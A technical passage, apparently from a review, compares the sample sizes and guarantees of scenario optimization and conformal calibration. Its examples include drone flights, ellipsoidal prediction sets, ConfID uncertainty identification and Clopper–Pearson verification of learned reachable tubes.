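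The Beta formula can underestimate or overestimate the average violation probability. In another of Calafiore's examples, each calibration rollout has two scores, and the rule accepts a new rollout if some calibration rollout was at least as bad on both. The boundary consists of the rollouts that no other rollout matches or exceeds on both scores. With 20 rollouts and independent uniform scores, the average violation probability is 15.7% when the boundary has three rollouts, while the Beta formula gives 14.3%. When the boundary has nine, the average is 31.5% and the formula gives 42.9%.

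Without any knowledge of p_n(k), an engineer can't say anything useful about the violation probability V given the observed size k. For any k ≥ 1 and any level below 100%, Calafiore constructs a rule that agrees with all its data and can be rebuilt from k samples, but whose violation probability exceeds that level whenever the observed size is k. The wait-and-judge bound ε(s) remains valid because β limits only the total probability of bad samples, meaning those for which V exceeds ε(s). Every sample with a particular s may be bad, as long as that total is at most β.

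## How many samples each method needs

Split calibration and a fully supported scenario program obey the same binomial sum, so one calculation gives the sample size for both. The engineer fixes ε, β, d and r and looks for the smallest N that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta .$$

Calibration is the case d = 1. For larger d, the condition applies to convex programs that discard no samples, or that discard them in batches as Romao and colleagues prescribe. If such a program is not fully supported, this N is still enough, though a smaller N might also be enough.

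### One variable and no discards

With d = 1 and r = 0 the sum is just (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the condition becomes

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this gives 90 samples. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives 13,809. The marginal guarantee only requires 1/(N + 1) ≤ α, so 19 samples are enough at α = 0.05 and 999 at α = 0.001. If each sample is a ten-second drone flight, 999 samples take less than three hours of flight time and 13,809 take more than 38 hours.

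Calibrating on more flights lowers the chance that an unlucky sample gives a threshold that misses its target. With 19 flights, as calculated earlier, V is above the 5% target in 38% of calibrations. With 999 flights and a target of 0.1%, it is above the target in 37%. Increasing the samples to 90 and 13,809 flights cuts these chances to 1% and one in a million. It also makes the typical threshold much more cautious than the target requires, since V then averages 1.1% and 0.007%. The extra flights and caution are worthwhile when one calibration has to serve many flights.

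Most of the increase in N from 90 to 13,809 comes from lowering ε. Lowering β from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ at ε = 0.05 raises N only from 90 to 270, and then lowering ε to 0.001 multiplies N by 51. Users of the scenario approach can therefore choose a tiny β. In *Scen-Opt*, a software toolbox for convex scenario programs, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) give 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ as typical choices.

Under the marginal rule, some sample sizes make better use of the data than others. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the gap between average coverage and the nominal level, which is zero only when α(N + 1) is a whole number. At α = 0.05, the gap is zero at N = 19, 39, 59 and so on. An engineer with 38 flights must use the largest score as the threshold, just as with 19, but one more flight would allow the second largest.

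### More variables, more discards

The table gives sample sizes for ε = α = 0.05 and β = 0.01. The last two columns are closed-form bounds, derived below, that are sufficient but not necessary.

| d | r | Marginal guarantee | PAC guarantee, exact | Square-root bound | Factor-2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19 | 90 | 93 | 185 |
| 1 | 10 | 219 | 398 | 485 | 585 |
| 1 | 100 | 2,019 | 2,504 | 2,700 | 4,185 |
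| 10 | 0 | 199 | 371 | 455 | 545 |
| 10 | 10 | 399 | 631 | 737 | 945 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,199 | 2,704 | 2,906 | 4,545 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,999 | 2,482 | 2,677 | 4,145 |
| 100 | 100 | 3,999 | 4,670 | 4,929 | 8,145 |

(With d = 100, batch discarding removes 100 scenarios at a time, so there is no row for r = 10.)

The number of samples needed depends only on the total r + d, so discarding a scenario increases it as much as adding a design variable. A threshold with 100 scores above it needs 2,504 samples, and a design with 100 variables and no discards needs 2,482. As the total grows, the PAC guarantee goes from needing 4.7 times as many samples as the marginal guarantee in the first row to 1.2 times as many in the last, because V varies less around its average when many scenarios determine the result.

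A calibrated threshold needs at least 90 samples, and an engineer may well want more. The three rows with d = 1 certify V ≤ 0.05 at the same confidence, but V averages 1.1% in the first, 2.8% in the second and 4.0% in the third. Larger samples therefore allow a threshold closer to the true 95th percentile of the errors, which for the drone means narrower tubes around the predicted paths.

An engineer who discards samples by some other rule, such as a greedy search, has to use the 2011 bound with the binomial coefficient in front. For d = 10 and r = 10, that coefficient is 92,378, and the exact requirement rises from 631 samples to 1,030.

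### Where the closed-form bounds come from

Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive explicit sample sizes with a short argument. Write m = r + d and pick any number a > 1. Multiplying the i-th term of the binomial sum by aᵐ⁻¹⁻ⁱ makes it no smaller, because i is at most m − 1. Extending the sum up to i = N only adds positive terms, and the binomial theorem then gives

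$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le a^{m-1}\Big(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\Big)^N .$$

Requiring the right side to be at most β, taking logarithms and using −ln(1 − x) ≥ x leads to the sufficient condition

$$N\ge\frac1\varepsilon\cdot\frac{a}{a-1}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+(m-1)\ln a\Big).$$

The choice of a determines the constant. Papers on scenario optimization often quote

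$$N\ge\frac2\varepsilon\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+m-1\Big),$$

which follows from a = 2 with some room to spare, since ln 2 is less than 1. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) uses this form for programs without discards, and O'Sullivan and colleagues use it for a one-variable program with r discards. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) has d where the others have d − 1, which adds 2/ε samples, or 40 at ε = 0.05. Setting a = e instead lowers the factor from 2 to e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

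Alamo and colleagues also prove a bound whose leading factor is 1:

$$N\ge\frac1\varepsilon\Big(m-1+\ln\frac1\beta+\sqrt{2(m-1)\ln\frac1\beta}\Big).$$

This is the square-root bound in the table. It is much better than the others for large m, but not always for small m. With d = 10 and no discards, the factor 1.58 gives 431 samples and the square-root bound gives 455. Campi and colleagues present the same bound, solved for ε, as a first estimate by hand. A computer finds the exact N instantly, and an engineer who instead relies on the factor-2 bound when calibrating with r = 0 collects about twice as many flights as necessary.

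The closed forms show more clearly how the sample size grows. N must be at least about ln(1/β)/ε, or the first term of the sum alone would exceed β. It must also be at least about m/ε, or V would average more than ε. The factor-2 bound shows that N = 2(m + ln(1/β))/ε is always enough, so the required N grows like (m + ln(1/β))/ε.

### Flights for design and flights for calibration

For a convex design that discards no samples, m = d and the sample size grows like (d + ln(1/β))/ε. For a threshold set at the largest score, it grows like ln(1/β)/ε, regardless of how many weights the model has. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, calibrating this threshold takes 1,146 flights. Designing the hovering circle, which has three variables, takes 1,649 flights, one fewer than the engineer recorded in the earlier example.

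The 1,146 flights don't include the ones used to train the model. No formula gives the number of training flights needed, and training flights provide no guarantee on their own. If the engineer trains on too few, calibration still returns a valid threshold, but the tubes may be too wide for the drone to get through the room. A fair comparison has to count both sets of flights, because a flight used for training can't also be used for calibration.

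The two totals can be close, as in the hovering circle example. The engineer could fix the center using a first set of flights and calibrate only the radius on 1,146 new ones, instead of optimizing both together. This saves flights if about 500 or fewer are enough to find a good center, which seems likely for a point on the floor. The circle may be slightly larger than necessary because its center isn't adjusted to the calibration flights. For a neural network, by contrast, the training set could easily be larger than the calibration set.

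### Does calibration need more data?

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that conformal calibration needs more data for a PAC guarantee than either scenario optimization or a holdout test. Their evidence is the Duffing oscillator experiment described earlier, in which scenario optimization and conformal calibration had different targets. Each method adjusted only the size of an ellipsoid fitted to 1,500 simulated states, so d = 1. The experiment used α = ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹.

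The calibration sizes come from a recipe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, which finds the number of samples N that keeps coverage within a chosen distance of 1 − α with high probability. A distance of 0.005 gave 72,347 samples, and a distance of 0.05 gave 1,047. The scenario program was then run on samples of the same sizes, discarding 3,231 points from the large sample and 6 from the small one. With the large sample, the two methods gave nearly identical ellipsoids. With the small one, calibration reduced the ellipsoid's volume by 3.2, while the scenario program reduced it by only 0.2.

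The sample is large because coverage must stay between 94.5% and 95.5%, which rules out thresholds that are too safe as well as those that are not safe enough. Halving the width of a narrow band like this roughly quadruples the sample. Marques (2023) tabulates the exact sizes in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. Keeping coverage within 0.05 of a nominal 95% with 99% probability requires 97 calibration points, while keeping it within 0.01 requires 3,132 and within 0.005 requires 12,578. A chance constraint allows thresholds that are safer than necessary, so verification does not need a band.

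Nor does either band certify the intended tolerance. Coverage of at least 94.5% means V ≤ 5.5%, and coverage of at least 90% means V ≤ 10%. The binomial sum shows what each procedure achieves at β = 10⁻⁹:

| N | Procedure | Scores above the threshold | Average V | Certified bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,047 | Conformal, α = 0.05 | 51 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,047 | Scenario, closed form | 6 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
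| 1,047 | Either method, exact sum | 15 | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 72,347 | Conformal, α = 0.05 | 3,616 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 72,347 | Scenario, closed form | 3,231 | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 72,347 | Either method, exact sum | 3,270 | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The closed form in the table is another shortcut. For one variable it permits at most

$$r\le\varepsilon N-\sqrt{2\varepsilon N\ln\frac1\beta}$$

discards. At N = 1,047 the right side is 52.35 − 46.58 = 5.77. Strictly, that allows only five, and Dietrich and colleagues rounded up to six. The rounding did no harm, because the exact sum is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for r = 15 and first exceeds β at r = 16, where it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The shortcut therefore gives up more than half of the permitted discards in the small sample. In the large sample it gives up only about 1% of them.

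Conformal calibration does not need more samples than scenario optimization for the same guarantee. To get V ≤ 0.05 with β = 10⁻⁹ from 1,047 samples, a conformal user can take the 16th largest score as the threshold, and the scenario program with 15 discards returns the same threshold. Either method needs 405 samples if the threshold is the largest score, and 701 if six scores lie above it. The conformal threshold used in the experiment, by contrast, had a 46% chance of giving V > 0.05 at N = 1,047.

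### A proposition with a negative number of discards

Proposition 1 of Dietrich and colleagues, which uses one number ε as both the marginal level and the PAC tolerance, has a further problem. It requires both methods to keep the same number of scores. Substituting the closed form for r, they obtain

$$1-\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\varepsilon N\ln\frac1\beta}$$

and solve this for ε, which gives the earlier value of roughly 1/(2N ln(1/β)).

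The trouble appears when we put this ε back into the formula for the discards. The square root is equal to 1 − ε, so

$$r=\varepsilon N-(1-\varepsilon)=\varepsilon(N+1)-1 .$$

The value of r is negative unless ε is at least 1/(N + 1). For any β below 0.6, the solution for ε is smaller than that, whatever N is. Then r lies between −1 and 0, and the rounding in the conformal formula turns it into −1, so the methods would have to keep N + 1 scores out of N. Dietrich and colleagues report that solving their equations jointly is numerically unstable, which they attribute to the magnitude of the variables. A simpler explanation is that no valid solution exists for any β that an engineer would choose.

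The proposition would still fail with the exact sum in place of the closed form. If ε = α = (r + 1)/(N + 1), then ε is the average of V. Whenever that average is below one half, V exceeds it more than a third of the time, so β can't be small.

The equivalence itself does not depend on the proposition, because matching N and r directly already makes both methods return the same score.

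## Calibrating several parameters without splitting the data

Split calibration gives the drone round tubes because it sets only one number, the threshold. Suppose the dynamics model's errors are large along the direction of flight and small sideways. An elliptical cross-section would leave the planner more room, but the threshold can only scale a shape, so the engineer has to get the shape from other data. If flights are scarce, the engineer has to use some of them for the shape and the rest for the threshold.

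Scenario theory makes splitting the data unnecessary. The engineer treats all d numbers that describe the set as design variables, requires the set to contain every recorded outcome except r discarded ones, and minimizes its size. If the program is convex and the engineer discards outcomes in batches, the engineer can use the binomial sum to certify the set's shape and size together from the same N samples.

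Each extra parameter reduces the number of allowed discards by one. With N = 2,000, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, r + d can be at most 57. A single threshold can therefore leave 56 scores above it, while an ellipse in the plane, with d = 3, allows 54 discards. Sets with more than 57 parameters can't be certified with this method.

### Bands and zonotopes

The narrowest straight band around 100 points was an early example of such a set. Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009), in *Interval predictor models*, developed predictors that return an interval instead of a single value, and related their reliability to the complexity of the model and the number of observations. The interval's width can depend on the input. For an input z with features ψ(z), such as the drone's speed, a common choice is

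$$c^\top\psi(z)\;\pm\;\big(h_0+h_1\lVert\psi(z)\rVert\big).$$

The coefficients c, h₀ and h₁ enter linearly, so a linear program finds the narrowest such band. Here d is the number of features plus two. In *Interval Predictor Models for Robust System Identification*, Crespo, Kenny and colleagues require only that the model's outputs depend continuously on its parameters.

With several outputs, separate intervals form a box, which wastes space when the errors are correlated. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* instead puts the uncertainty inside the predictor. The engineer adds unknown offsets u to a neural network's outputs and to some of the constants in its hidden layers, then linearizes the network in u. If each offset u_j can range from −a_j to a_j, the prediction set is a zonotope,

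$$\{\,f(z)+D(z)u:\ |u_j|\le a_j,\ j=1,\dots,d\,\},$$

where f(z) is the original prediction and D(z) holds the sensitivity of each output to each offset. These sensitivities vary with the input, and so does the shape of the set. A linear program chooses the half-widths a_j to make the sets small, subject to the condition that for every sample some admissible u reproduces the observed output.

To remove outliers, the paper offers an exhaustive search, a greedy search, and a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for keeping or dropping each sample. The greedy search was nearly as good as the exhaustive one and much faster. None of the three follows the batch rule, so the guarantee is the 2011 bound with its binomial coefficient.

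Even without discards, the extra parameters weaken the guarantee. On five of the regression tasks, the zonotope had 15 parameters, calibrated on 1,000 points. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on its violation probability was 2.0%, compared with 0.4% for a box made of two conformal intervals. On a small data set on building energy use, with about 77 calibration points, the bounds were 25% and 5%, respectively.

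The zonotopes were generally smaller than the boxes at similar test coverage, especially when the outputs were correlated, as they are for solar power in consecutive hours. But the experiments compared the methods at equal numbers of outliers rather than equal guarantees, and they left out conformal methods that learn a shape from additional data. The results are therefore good evidence for using flexible shapes, but not evidence against splitting the data.

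### Fitting an ellipse and its size together

A more direct test comes from Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*. They let the nonconformity score depend on several parameters, with a score of at most zero meaning that the output lies in the prediction set. Their convex method, RemMCP, works for any score for which the acceptable parameters form a convex set for each sample. For an ellipse centered on the prediction, the program is

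$$\min_L\;-\sum_j\log L_{jj}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert L^\top(y_i-f(z_i))\rVert\le1,\qquad i=1,\dots,N,$$

where L is a lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal. Up to a constant, the objective is the logarithm of the ellipse's area. RemMCP discards samples in batches of d, as Romao and colleagues prescribe, so it has both a marginal and a PAC guarantee.

RemMCP also improves on the Bonferroni correction, the usual way of calibrating several margins. Suppose the drone needs a horizontal and a vertical margin that together fail on at most 10% of flights on average. Bonferroni calibrates each margin at 5%, so with 199 flights each margin has nine errors above it. RemMCP runs nine rounds, and in each round it removes the flights with the largest remaining horizontal and vertical errors. This removes the nine largest errors in each direction, so neither margin can be wider than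 its Bonferroni counterpart. If one flight had extreme errors in both directions, RemMCP can remove another flight as well, and the margins may be narrower.

Lützow and colleagues tested the ellipse on simulated cars at an intersection, predicting each car's position three seconds ahead. They used 2,000 calibration points, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, and repeated the calibration 500 times:

| Method | Points for shape | Points for threshold | Points left out | Average coverage | Average area |
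|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RemMCP | 2,000 | the same 2,000 | 54 | about 97% | 5.64 |
| Half split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 97.9% | 6.82 |
| Quarter split | 1,500 | 500 | 5 | 98.8% | 7.55 |

With only 500 points to set the threshold, a PAC guarantee at such a small β allows at most five scores above it, so the ellipse has to be larger than the 5% tolerance requires.

Splitting explains only part of the difference in area, though. The split methods took their shape from the covariance of the errors, whereas RemMCP minimized the area directly. With a marginal guarantee of 95%, both methods covered about 95% on average, and RemMCP's ellipse had an area of 5.08, compared with 5.85 for the half split. That is 13% smaller, compared with 17% under the PAC guarantee, so most of RemMCP's advantage probably comes from the better fit. An ellipse with three parameters also doesn't need 1,000 points to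 fit its shape. Using 1,500 points to set the threshold would allow 37 scores above it, for an average coverage of 97.5%, but the experiment did not include that split.

### More outputs, fewer useful discards

An ellipsoid for n outputs has n(n + 1)/2 parameters, so d grows quickly. Lützow and colleagues varied the number of outputs on a supply-chain data set, with the same N, ε and β:

| Outputs | Parameters d | Discards r | Discards outside the final set | Average coverage |
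|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 54 | 92% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 68% | 98.2% |
| 6 | 21 | 21 | 53% | 98.8% |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | none discarded | 99.2% |

With two outputs, RemMCP's sets had an average volume of 0.091, compared with 0.111 for the half split. With four or more outputs, the half split gave the smallest sets. At six outputs, its average volume was below 0.02, compared with 0.051 for RemMCP.

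Because d takes up more of the total of 57, fewer discards remain, and they come only in whole batches. The programs are also far from fully supported, so many discards only fill up batches and do not shrink the ellipsoid.

For non-convex shapes, the same work proposes RelMCP, which penalizes violations and then certifies the result from its complexity, as Garatti and Campi do. The experiments used a heuristic version that picks the penalties adaptively and only estimates the complexity, so it has no proven guarantee. For a union of three ellipses around the predicted car position, this version gave an average area of 2.76, only slightly smaller than the half split's 2.79. Each calibration took about 53 seconds, compared with five milliseconds for the half split.

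### ConfID: bounds that reproduce measured flights

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) calibrates a whole dynamics model instead of a prediction set. Its method, ConfID, keeps a nominal model, such as the drone's equations of motion, and searches for small bounds on the disturbances, input errors and sensor noise. The bounds must be large enough that the model could have produced every measured trace (the recorded outputs of one rollout). For a pendulum, the five bounds are on the initial angle, initial velocity, torque, disturbance and noise.

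ConfID offers three versions of this requirement:

- Reachset conformance: at each time step, the measured output is one that the model can reach.
- Trace conformance: a single choice of disturbances reproduces the whole output sequence.
- Simulation conformance: the model also reproduces the measured states, step by step, which requires measuring them.

In an experiment with a simulated quadrotor, models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen traces, although their output sets were nearly the same size as those of models fitted for trace conformance. Models fitted for simulation conformance met all three requirements, but their sets were about 1.67 times as wide per output.

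Let the vector a hold the d bounds. ConfID linearizes the model around the planned flight and writes Δᵢ for the difference between the i-th measured trace and the planned outputs. For trace conformance, it solves the linear program

$$\min_{a\ge0,\;w}\;c^\top a\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_iw_i=\Delta_i,\quad |w_i|\le Ha,\qquad i=1,\dots,N .$$

The vector wᵢ is a history of initial error, disturbances and noise that could have produced trace i. The matrix Mᵢ converts this history into outputs, H applies the bounds at every time step, and c measures how much each bound enlarges the reachable outputs. The other two versions change only the constraints.

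At first sight, this program has far too many variables for the scenario bound. The quadrotor has six bounds on its initial state and ten on its inputs, so d = 16. Over ten time steps, each history wᵢ adds 106 more variables, or 21,200 for 200 traces. But the engineer does not need the histories themselves, only to know that they exist. Let Aᵢ be the set of all bounds a for which some history explains trace i. The program is then equivalent to

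$$\min_{a\ge0}\;c^\top a\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\in A_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,N .$$

Each Aᵢ is convex because it is the projection of a polyhedron, and it depends on trace i alone because each history appears only in the constraints of its own trace. The convex scenario theorem therefore applies with d = 16. An unknown mass shared by all the traces would count as another design variable. There is no need to compute the projections, because the original linear program gives the same a.

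The linearization introduces errors. ConfID bounds them and adds their negatives to the model's uncertainty, so that the nonlinear model can reproduce everything the linearized one can. When Lützow and colleagues increased the disturbances without this step, coverage under simulation conformance dropped from about 90% to 70%. Including the step gave coverage of about 96% and made the sets 7% to 30% larger.

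They checked the guarantees on the pendulum in 2,400 repetitions. Coverage fell below the 99%-confidence bound in five, while the theorem allows 24. The coverage bound was conservative for reachset and trace conformance because only two or three traces, on average, determined the five bounds.

### Twelve calibration traces

To measure the effect of splitting, Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with a split version. The split version solves the linear program on 188 of the 200 quadrotor traces, then multiplies all 16 bounds by the smallest single factor that lets the model reproduce the other 12 traces. ConfID guarantees at least 90% coverage with 86% confidence, and the split version guarantees it with 72% confidence. In 50 repetitions, each tested on 100 new traces, ConfID's coverage never fell below 90%, while the split version's fell below 90% in up to 12 repetitions.

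They chose 12 calibration traces because that is the smallest number for which the split version's marginal guarantee is at least as good as ConfID's. The average violation probability is at most 1/13, or 7.7%, for the split version and 16/201, or 8.0%, for ConfID, but the corresponding Beta distributions have standard deviations of 7.1 and 1.9 percentage points. With 12 traces, the split version can miss the 90% target with probability 0.9¹², or 28%, which is about 14 of 50 repetitions. The observed failures are about what one would expect from such a small calibration set.

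A slightly larger calibration set removes the difference in confidence. With 19 traces, the split version guarantees 90% coverage with confidence 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86.5%, just above ConfID's 85.7%. With 44 traces, its confidence is 99%, and ConfID would need 262 traces to match it.

Using more calibration traces would probably enlarge the sets only slightly. The two versions' sets had the same average size, and the size of the split version's sets varied by about 4% between repetitions. If the rescaling factor caused all of that variation, going from 12 to 19 calibration traces would enlarge the sets by roughly 1.5%, and going to 44 would enlarge them by 3% to 4%, whether the factors have a uniform or an exponential upper tail. Using seven fewer traces to determine the shape should hardly matter when 181 remain.

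The engineer can also improve the split version without moving any traces, by never letting the rescaling factor fall below one. A smaller factor would shrink bounds that already reproduced 188 traces. With this restriction, the final model misses the 90% target only if the bounds from the 188 traces missed it and rescaling on the 12 calibration traces did not enlarge them enough. The scenario theorem limits the probability of the first event to 21.5%. Given those bounds, the second has probability at most 28%, because the calibration traces are independent of the others. The probability of both is therefore at most about 6%, which gives a confidence of 94%.

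ConfID's certificate is also pessimistic. Its coverage on the quadrotor averaged about 97%. By the leave-one-out argument, this suggests that about six traces, or a few more, usually determined the solution, rather than 16. If the engineer sets β = 0.02 in advance and at most eight traces turn out to determine the solution, the wait-and-judge bound certifies 90% coverage with 98% confidence.

### How many parameters are worth calibrating jointly

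The comparison depends heavily on d. For 200 traces and a target of 90% coverage, the table gives the confidence from joint optimization and the number of calibration traces that a split version needs to match it, with the ordinary rescaling:

| Parameters d | Confidence, joint | Calibration traces to match | Traces left for the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.999% | 111 | 89 |
| 7 | 99.985% | 84 | 116 |
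| 16 | 85.7% | 19 | 181 |
| 25 | 14.5% | 2 | 198 |

With five or seven parameters, a calibration set needs at least 40% of the data to match the joint certificate, so joint optimization is the better choice if traces are hard to obtain and the engineer wants high confidence. With 25 parameters, the joint certificate is nearly worthless, and a small calibration set gives a much better one.

Keeping d small can require separate data. For an industrial robot, ConfID's default choice of directions would have given at least 24 parameters. Lützow and colleagues reduced this to seven for reachset and trace conformance by tying many bounds together in fixed proportions. They estimated these proportions from two trajectories they had set aside.

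Splitting suits large or non-convex models, because calibration needs only a family of sets that grow with a single factor, no matter how the engineer found their shape. It has little downside when calibration data are plentiful. The engineer may not need to divide the calibration data at all, since the shape can be estimated from the flights that trained the dynamics model or from a simulator. Errors on training flights are usually smaller than errors on new flights, but their proportions may still be about right, and the threshold corrects the overall size.

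## Testing a fixed learned controller: failure counts and conformal claims

Suppose the engineer has frozen the drone's controller and only wants to know how often it fails. The holdout test, which counts k failures in N fresh rollouts, is enough for that. The network's size and training method don't matter, as long as none of the test flights influenced the controller.

### From a failure count to a limit

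Because V is fixed in such a test, k follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability V. The holdout bound is

$$\bar\varepsilon(k)=\max\Big\{\varepsilon\in[0,1]:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\ge\beta\Big\}.$$

This is the highest failure probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is still at least β. It is called the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, and the method was published in 1934.

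*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a short proof that the limit is below V with probability less than β. The sum decreases as ε grows, so the limit is below V only if the sum at ε = V is less than β. The sum also increases with k, so this happens only for failure counts up to some k₀. The probability of observing k₀ or fewer failures is the sum evaluated at k = k₀ and ε = V, which is less than β. The proof works for every V, so the engineer doesn't need to know its value.

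For 1,000 test flights, the limits are:

| Failures k | Observed rate | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 1.31% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% | 2.00% |

To check a chance constraint, the engineer accepts the controller if the limit is at most ε. At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the drone passes if it fails at most four of 1,000 flights, since four failures give a limit of 0.91%. An unacceptable controller passes with probability at most β. Vincent and colleagues checked this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep its body at a safe height in at least 70% of runs. They tested each of 20 control sequences 1,000 times at β = 0.2, using ten rollouts per test. Every sequence that violated the requirement passed fewer than 20% of its tests.

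At the same ε and β, a short test limits the chance of passing an unsafe controller as well as a long one does, but it rejects more good controllers. For example, a drone can pass by completing 299 flights without a failure. A drone that fails on 0.5% of flights meets the requirement, but it passes this test only 22% of the time, compared with 44% for the 1,000-flight test.

### Three cars and a landing rocket

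*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) derives the same formula differently and applies it to a much larger test. Its main example has three cars that drive at constant speed and can only steer. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, which gives nine state variables. The backward reachable tube is the set of starting states that lead to a collision however the cars steer.

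To find the tube, one computes for every state the smallest gap between any two cars over the coming trajectory under the best possible steering, minus the collision distance. If this value is positive, the cars can avoid a collision. Grid methods, the usual way to compute these values, become impractical beyond about five dimensions. Lin and Bansal instead used DeepReach, a toolbox that trains a neural network to approximate the value function and also yields a steering policy. Learning errors can give unsafe states a positive value, so their candidate safe set contains only the states whose learned value exceeds some level.

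They then drew N random states from the candidate set, simulated the learned policy from each, and counted the k collisions. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 states led to a collision. The observed failure rate is 0.0198% and the upper limit at 90% confidence is 0.0208%, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe at that confidence. With this many samples, requiring much higher confidence lowers the bound only slightly, to about 99.973% at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

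An earlier method by Lin and Bansal could certify only sets in which no sampled state failed. The sample size of 3,684,118 comes from that method and is the smallest N that certifies ε = 10⁻⁵ at β = 10⁻¹⁶ without a failure. For the three cars, the largest such set had a volume of 0.56, apparently as a share of the state space. When they accepted some failures and lowered the certified safety from 99.999% to 99.974%, the volume rose to 0.81. The earlier method had evidently excluded a large, almost entirely safe region because of a few badly learned states.

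They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes, giving overcautious errors a weight of only 0.001, so that training concentrated on states that looked safer than they were. At 99.99% safety and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the certified volumes changed as follows:

| Problem | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing, six state variables | 0.334 | 0.366 |
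| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last problem, the original network had no level at which its safe set met the target.

Lin and Bansal derived their bound twice. In the scenario version, they treated each simulated state as a constraint on a single threshold and discarded the k constraints that failed. In the conformal version, they used the negative of the smallest gap as the score and set α = (k + 1)/(N + 1), which puts the threshold at the largest score among the safe trajectories. Both versions led to the binomial sum above, and Lin and Bansal concluded that the two methods are equivalent. The equivalence holds when r, the number of discarded constraints, is fixed in advance, but they set r to the observed k.

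### The objection

Coppola and Mazo object that α = (k + 1)/(N + 1) depends on the calibration data, but the conformal level must be fixed before seeing that data. The scenario version has the same defect.

Two of Lin and Bansal's intermediate claims show the error. The first is that the safe fraction of the set follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. But the set was fixed before the test, so its safe fraction is a single number and has no distribution. The second, made by analogy with the marginal conformal guarantee, is that a fresh state is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). Because k is taken from the data, this is an estimate rather than a bound. If a controller fails on 1% of flights, a test with 1,000 flights gives nine or fewer failures about 46% of the time, and the claimed probability of safety is then too high.

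Coppola and Mazo argue that conformal prediction can't bound a failure probability this way even when the level is fixed. Their example has two calibration rollouts, each scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. When 2/3 ≤ α < 1, the threshold is the smaller of the two scores. If at least one rollout succeeds, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set contains only "success". If both fail, the threshold is 1 and the set contains both outcomes. For these α, the PAC guarantee is that coverage is at least 1 − ε with probability at least ε².

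With ε = 0.5, the guarantee is at least 50% coverage in at least 25% of calibrations. If the true failure probability is 0.6, the prediction "success" is right only 40% of the time and misses the coverage target. The prediction "success or failure" is always right, and the predictor gives it when both rollouts fail, which happens with probability 0.36. The guarantee therefore holds, but only because the predictor sometimes predicts both outcomes. Coppola and Mazo confirmed this pattern by simulation for 99 values of ε.

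Now suppose one of the two rollouts fails. Because the true failure probability is 0.6, Coppola and Mazo call it clearly false to conclude, with 25% confidence, that the probability is at most 0.5.

Coppola and Mazo find the same mistake in two other papers. In *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024) applied Lin and Bansal's verification method to systems they could simulate but had no equations for, including a car with slipping wheels and a four-legged robot. Vincent and colleagues had remarked that conformal prediction reduces to the Clopper–Pearson limit when applied to pass/fail outcomes, which Coppola and Mazo say they have disproved.

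### Why the number is still right

For a set fixed before the test, Lin and Bansal's formula is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which has its own proof. The figure of 99.979% is therefore valid, provided they chose the set without looking at the test samples. Vincent and colleagues' theorem also holds, because they proved it directly from the binomial distribution and mentioned conformal prediction only in a closing remark.

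That remark is also correct, as the two-sample example helps to show. A confidence level describes how often a rule's limit is correct over repeated samples. The rule reports a limit of 0.5 if at least one rollout succeeds and a limit of 1 if both fail. When the true failure probability is 0.6, its limit is correct in 36% of samples, more than the stated 25%. The Clopper–Pearson limit at 25% confidence is also exactly 0.5 for one failure in two rollouts, and 1 for two failures. Predicting everything corresponds to reporting the trivial limit of 1, which any valid confidence rule must sometimes do.

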